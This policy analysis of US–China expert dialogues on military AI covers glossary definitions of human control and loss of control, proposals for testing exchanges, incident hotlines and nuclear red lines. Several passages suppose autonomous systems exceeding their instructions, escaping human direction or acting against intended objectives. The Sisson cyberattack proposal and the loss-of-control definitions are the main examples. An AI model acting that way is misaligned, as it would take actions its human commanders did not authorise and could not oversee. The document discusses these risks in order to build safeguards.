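The Chinese experts' level of official support is harder to judge. Founders Pledge found that both sides in such dialogues generally expect the other to brief its government. Chinese participants often read prepared statements that follow the party line in formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. Beijing therefore probably knew about the paper and let the experts continue. That suggests official tolerance, which is a weaker signal than approval and almost no evidence of whether the PLA would join an official exchange. The subtitle of the CSIS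 article, "China's Military Does Not Want to Talk", is much more pessimistic about the PLA's willingness.

American sceptics could object that the dialogue teaches the PLA how to make its weapons work. The participants know that some of the people they meet are gathering information. The former official did not mind: "We actually want to impart information." The official also said that detailed talks were in China's interest too, because nobody wants a weapon to do something its makers did not intend. This is a good argument for preventing accidents, but a Chinese missile that reliably ignored ferries would probably also be better at finding American destroyers. The United States would have to accept some of that improvement in targeting to reduce the risk of accidents.

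### Whether officials have used it

The clearest connection to government is on the American side. Before the Thailand meeting, the American participants discussed their plans with Pentagon officials working on policy and emerging technology, and they intended to report back. The former official could only hope that "the same thing happens on the Chinese side".

There is no public record of an official from either country citing the paper since. It appeared about a month before a new American administration took office, which probably reduced its influence. Several of its ideas, such as retesting a system before a new use, are also in the document from the 2026 summit in Spain, which China and the United States both declined to endorse. The summit document may not have drawn on the paper, because specialists in many countries recommend the same things.

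The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which China submitted to the UN in April 2025, and CNAS's summary both use the phrase "agile governance". The Chinese government uses it to mean assessing and reducing risks without hindering innovation, while in CNAS's summary it means a more flexible way of developing software. Mao Ning had also used the phrase before the experts finished, so its appearance in the submission is not a sign of their influence.

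The dialogue has also taken up other subjects. INHR and CNAS still describe it as mainly about military AI, but INHR received a $200,000 grant in 2025 for talks on biosecurity and advanced AI, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. That December, Chinese, American and Indian experts presented the group's recommendations on AI and biology at an event at the UN in Geneva, which INHR announced in *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025).

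Fifteen named organisations endorsed those recommendations, including a Tianjin University biosafety centre and a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory. CNAS's summary of the testing paper lists no endorsers. Chinese institutions may find it easier to publicly support work against bioterrorism than advice on how the PLA should test its weapons.

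## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the exchanges Chinese experts say they would accept

Public accounts of the testing paper name none of its Chinese authors. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which have held another Track 2 dialogue since October 2019, name most of its Chinese members and often publish their views separately from the Americans'. This makes it easier to see what the Chinese members would accept. Between them, Chinese experts have endorsed exchanges on terminology, incidents, evaluation methods, scenario exercises, crisis communication and nuclear red lines. None has offered test data, access to weapons in service or inspections.

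### Who takes part and how it works

The idea came out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, after which Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Xiao Qian of CISS told this story at a webinar, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by Andrew Forrest, pays for the dialogue. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

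Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon policy chief, was leading the American team by 2025. Tsinghua CISS's interim report (2024) on the dialogue names 17 people on the Chinese team. Most are academics, and two are retired senior colonels who taught or did research at the PLA's National Defense University. It also lists "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two professors from another PLA institution, the National University of Defense Technology, joined the group that wrote the Chinese glossary. The dialogue therefore has some contact with the PLA's academics, though none of the named members is known to command forces or approve weapons.

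The two teams published nothing for the first few years. They began by exchanging memos, and Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thinks the most useful were those on how AI fails. If either side believes the other doesn't know about these failures, it will expect its rival to field weapons carelessly and may cut its own testing to keep up. The memos showed each team that the other understood the technology.

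Later the teams played war games using scenarios by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, in which nobody could tell which country was China and which was the United States. When the teams met in person, Chinese and American experts sometimes played on the same side. The games covered accidents with conventional weapons, disinformation, and AI in nuclear crises. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that invented scenarios also made up for the shortage of real military cases.

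Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but that tension between the governments had limited its progress. New American sanctions made the meetings harder.

### What the glossaries mean by control

By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings had proposed 42. The two sides published separate sets of unofficial definitions in August 2024 and have added to them since. In February 2025, for example, they discussed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

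The two entries on "meaningful human control" come from the Brookings glossary and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons | Confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and before a strike |
| What they must know | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure the action is lawful | Not specified |
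| Testing and training | Both required | Not mentioned |
| Origin | Adapted from a paper by two American scholars | A scholars' concept, "not an official military term" |

Suppose a destroyer's ship-recognition software labels a ferry as a warship in haze, and an officer confirms the target and fires. If nobody had tested the software in haze, this could still count as meaningful human control under the Chinese entry, but it would not meet the American definition, which requires testing and an informed officer.

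The Chinese definition is also stricter because it requires a person to confirm the target before the strike. An American operator who knows that a patch of sea contains only enemy warships could release a loitering munition and let it choose among them. This may satisfy the American definition, because the operator has made an informed decision to use the weapon.

The gap on testing is also smaller than these two entries suggest. CISS's separate entry on "controllability" requires human judgement in AI research and development and the ability to evaluate what AI does. But its entry on transparency adds that openness must not harm national interests. A Chinese official could therefore agree that AI should be transparent and still refuse to explain how the PLA tests it.

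The differing definitions of "loss of control" could cause trouble sooner, because the two governments are setting up a channel for AI incidents. In the American glossary, loss of control means that people cannot direct or oversee a system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military law scholar Li Qiang, also covers a system that "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", even if people can still stop it. Software that mistook a ferry for a warship would arguably meet the Chinese definition, but not the American one if the crew could still switch it off. If the channel required reports of every "loss of control", Beijing could expect Washington to report such an error when Washington didn't think it had to.

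Li also includes terrorists' use of AI to learn how to make nuclear or biological weapons. Americans would more often call that misuse, since the AI may be doing what its user wants.

### The papers of November 2025

The dialogue's members have also published proposals side by side. In November 2025 Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggested a way to decide which military AI dangers to address first, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao replied.

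Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis might begin with a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI provocatively. Ranking such dangers by risk would mean multiplying the probability of each by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. She suggests instead either counting the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system or starting with the systems closest to deployment. She writes that both methods are imperfect but that this does not excuse inaction.

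Kahl proposed specific exchanges:

- a shared list of failure types and incidents
- principles and documented processes for testing military AI, "not code"
- notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI, followed by reports on safety lessons
- standard procedures for communicating when a military AI system causes unintended effects
- a promise not to imitate or manipulate official messages with AI
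- human authorization for any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems

Sun's proposals focused more on classifying failures and controlling crises. He proposed logging errors by type and impact, and writing regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its makers expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. He did not say that either country should share these records with the other. He endorsed joint exercises and suggested they cover accidental escalation in contested waters or along land borders. He also wanted crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a genuine failure from a hostile act.

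He thinks people should be able to approve or stop decisions in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attacks, but that some surveillance and logistics systems could eventually run without constant supervision. The ship recogniser is hard to place under this distinction, because a navy might classify it as surveillance even though someone could later use its label to fire on a ship.

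Xiao was more cautious than either of them. She wanted each government to define the sensitive areas where cooperation was impossible and then stop enlarging them. Outside those areas, the two could share safety principles and best practices and help each other with training. She did not say whether military testing would count as a sensitive area.

### The September 2026 proposals

The same dialogue produced the nuclear-style safeguards that experts proposed shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Two participants, Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, described them in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne reported each author's proposals separately.

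Sisson argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposed four measures:

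- red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems
- protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase for different levels of autonomy
- a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents

Jiang's third measure would address the gap between the glossaries. In an earlier policy brief, he wrote that defining the phrase in practice would require more research on actual military uses of AI. That research would be difficult without some information from the two militaries.

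The red lines in September were narrower than Kahl's promise of the previous year. Kahl's promise would forbid a general from ordering an AI system to disable the other side's missile-warning network. Sisson's rule would allow it because a human began the attack, and Jiang's apparently would too. Their rules would reduce the danger of an attack that nobody ordered but leave both countries free to plan a deliberate one.

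The hotline has drawn the most doubt. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, argues that Chinese officials will not talk to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". An exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over by then. For the hotline to work, Chinese leaders would have to authorise officers in advance to share basic facts.

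### Which exchanges Chinese experts have endorsed

The table includes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who is not on CISS's published member lists. The others in the table have taken part in the Brookings dialogue. "General" means the author was writing about AI risks as a whole, mostly civilian ones.

| Exchange | Who endorsed it, and when | Military or civilian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | CISS team, 2024; Xiao, May 2026; Jiang, September 2026 | CISS and Jiang: military; Xiao: general |
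| Incident reporting | Xiao and Cai, May 2026; Qi Haotian, June 2026 | Xiao and Cai: general; Qi: military |
| Evaluation methods | Xiao and Cai, May 2026; Qi, June 2026 | Xiao and Cai: general; Qi: military |
| Scenario exercises | Sun, November 2025 (joint); Xiao, May 2026 (joint or parallel) | Sun: military; Xiao: general |
| Crisis communication | Sun, November 2025; Cai, May 2026; Qi, June 2026; Jiang, September 2026 | Sun, Qi and Jiang: military; Cai: general |
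| Red lines in nuclear command | Sun and Cai, May 2026; Jiang, September 2026 | Military |

Every type of exchange has at least one Chinese supporter who had military AI in mind, but exchanging evaluation methods, the type closest to test and evaluation, has only one.

That supporter is Qi Haotian of Peking University, a Chinese member of the dialogue. In the CISS collection of June 2026, Qi wrote that the two countries could "perhaps even, in the future" share some testing and validation practices and information about the safety of algorithms, in a "limited and localized" way, to reduce the risk of a major misjudgement. Kahl, an American member, separately proposed a very similar exchange on military testing, covering principles and processes but not code. Qi attached far more qualifications to the idea than Kahl did.

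Qi was more definite about incidents. The two governments should have a regular channel on military AI and use it promptly after an accident or anomaly. It should not try to settle blame. Its job would be to establish whether the anomaly is real, contained, faked or spreading, and a short template would list what to send:

- when it happened
- which sector it affects
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it
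- signs that someone has faked the data
- what the sender has done to contain it

If an American drone ship drifted towards a Chinese port, the message might be that one vessel lost its navigation software at 4.10 a.m., that the Navy is fairly confident a fault was the cause and has found no false signals, and that it has recalled the other five ships. This would give Beijing enough information to hold its fire while revealing very little about how the software works. A fixed template might also partly answer Freeman, because Chinese leaders could approve it once, before any crisis.

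Dong Ting, another CISS researcher, would have the two governments use the existing crisis channels when fake videos or similar material appear. They would take a few hours to consult and check the material before responding politically.

### Xiao's narrow agenda

Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese reactions to the summit, summarises what she proposed instead. The two countries should work on narrow issues where their interests overlap and the risks are clearly shared. She gave four examples:

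- technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety
- joint or parallel exercises on AI risks
- talks about terminology and ways of classifying risk
- ways to communicate about AI incidents

These exchanges resemble what the dialogue had already been doing for years, so they are realistic for scholars and perhaps also for officials. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) gave examples of shared risks that were mostly cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of people outside government. She listed confidence-building in military AI separately from joint discussions on safety testing, so she may not have meant those discussions to cover weapons that use AI.

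### Cai's three conditions

Cai supports many of the same exchanges but says more about the terms. She set out three principles in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily.

Exchanges would have to be reciprocal, with both countries sharing their methods for reporting incidents, evaluating models and attacking them in tests to find faults. China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. That rules out American experts simply inspecting Chinese models against an American standard, but it would allow each country to explain its own methods.

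Cooperation should focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI in nuclear command. Cai does not want governments to use security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

**Openness.** A few technological powers should not run global AI governance as a closed club, and developing countries should have a part in it.

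Cai was writing mainly about civilian AI. Her condition that exchanges have a bounded scope would suit a military exchange, since two navies could agree to discuss only ship-recognition software. Her condition of openness would be harder to meet, because neither navy would describe its tests in front of a hundred other governments. They could perhaps publish general lessons afterwards.

Reciprocity might favour the American side at first. Schneider said at the 2025 webinar that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while the dialogue's participants were "still waiting" for similar documents from China. If each country had to match what the other disclosed, the PLA would have to disclose more than it has so far. Cai does not ask for unequal disclosure, though Chinese officials could argue for it on the grounds that publishing a policy is easier for the country that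 leads.

### What nobody has offered

None of these Chinese experts has proposed giving the United States:

- the data the PLA uses to train or test its systems
- the results of its tests, including the conditions in which a system fails
- the software itself
- access to weapons in service
- inspections, or trials that technicians from both countries would run together

The American members have not asked for most of this either. Kahl explicitly excluded code, and he has written that opening military software to outsiders could expose its weaknesses. So the missing items are poor evidence of a specifically Chinese refusal. Experts on both sides exclude roughly the same exchanges, those that would reveal how well a particular weapon works.

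Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who has played in the war games, said that years of talks on responsible behaviour in cyberspace had produced norms that nobody could verify, so governments accused each other of breaking them. He hoped AI safety would go better because it is more technical and nobody wants AI out of control. But if the two militaries share only their methods, neither will know whether the other follows them, and the two governments could end up trading similar accusations.

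### How far these scholars speak for Beijing

CISS has close ties to the government. It does research for ministries including those of foreign affairs, science and finance, according to Xiao and colleagues. The foreign ministry's arms control department formally covers AI, so it is an obvious place to send ideas from the dialogue. Washington has no equivalent office and splits the subject among several agencies, AsiaOne notes.

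The Chinese glossary also follows official sources closely. It repeats the definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that China gave the UN in 2022 and cites the PLA's dictionary of military terms. These experts are probably reliable when they explain an existing Chinese position.

They are less reliable guides to what Beijing would do next. Lu told the webinar that he was giving only his personal understanding, and Schneider said that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. In the CISS collection, Sun advises against rushing into military dialogues or technical cooperation, while Qi can imagine sharing military testing practices one day. Their disagreement suggests that Beijing has not settled on a position, or at least has not told them.

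Neither government had publicly endorsed the safeguards that Sisson and Jiang proposed when AsiaOne reported on them in September.

### Whether an idea has reached policy

The strongest candidate for the dialogue's influence on official policy is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said two months later that the dialogue's members had already agreed on this principle and were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and attributed the progress to the dialogue's glossary.

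Several of the Chinese members were close enough to government that they could have made the idea familiar in Beijing. But the United States, Britain and France had made a stronger promise in 2022, and American officials had spent more than a year asking China to agree to the Lima sentence. The idea was also common among outside analysts. In February 2024 Sheehan told Axios that it would be "meaningful symbolism" without much sacrifice. The glossary came out less than three months before the summit, when the official negotiations were well advanced.

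The newsletter article on the May 2026 summit attributes the Lima statement to the official talks in Geneva, even though neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of that meeting. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have helped, but nobody has published a memo, a briefing or an official's recollection that shows how.

The AI incident channel of September 2026 is a weaker case. Xiao, Cai and Qi had all called for something like it by June, and Jiang proposed his military hotline only weeks before the governments announced the channel. But American officials proposed the channel, according to Lonergan, and officials had probably prepared it before Jiang's paper appeared. The Chinese scholars may have made it easier for Beijing to accept, since respected people at home already supported the idea.

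Qi writes that Track 2 dialogues have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. Qi says the next step is to get past "bureaucratic barriers" and bring the dialogues' findings into decisions about military security and building forces. Findings from an exchange on testing would have to reach the PLA, but CISS does not list the defence ministry among the ministries that commission its research.
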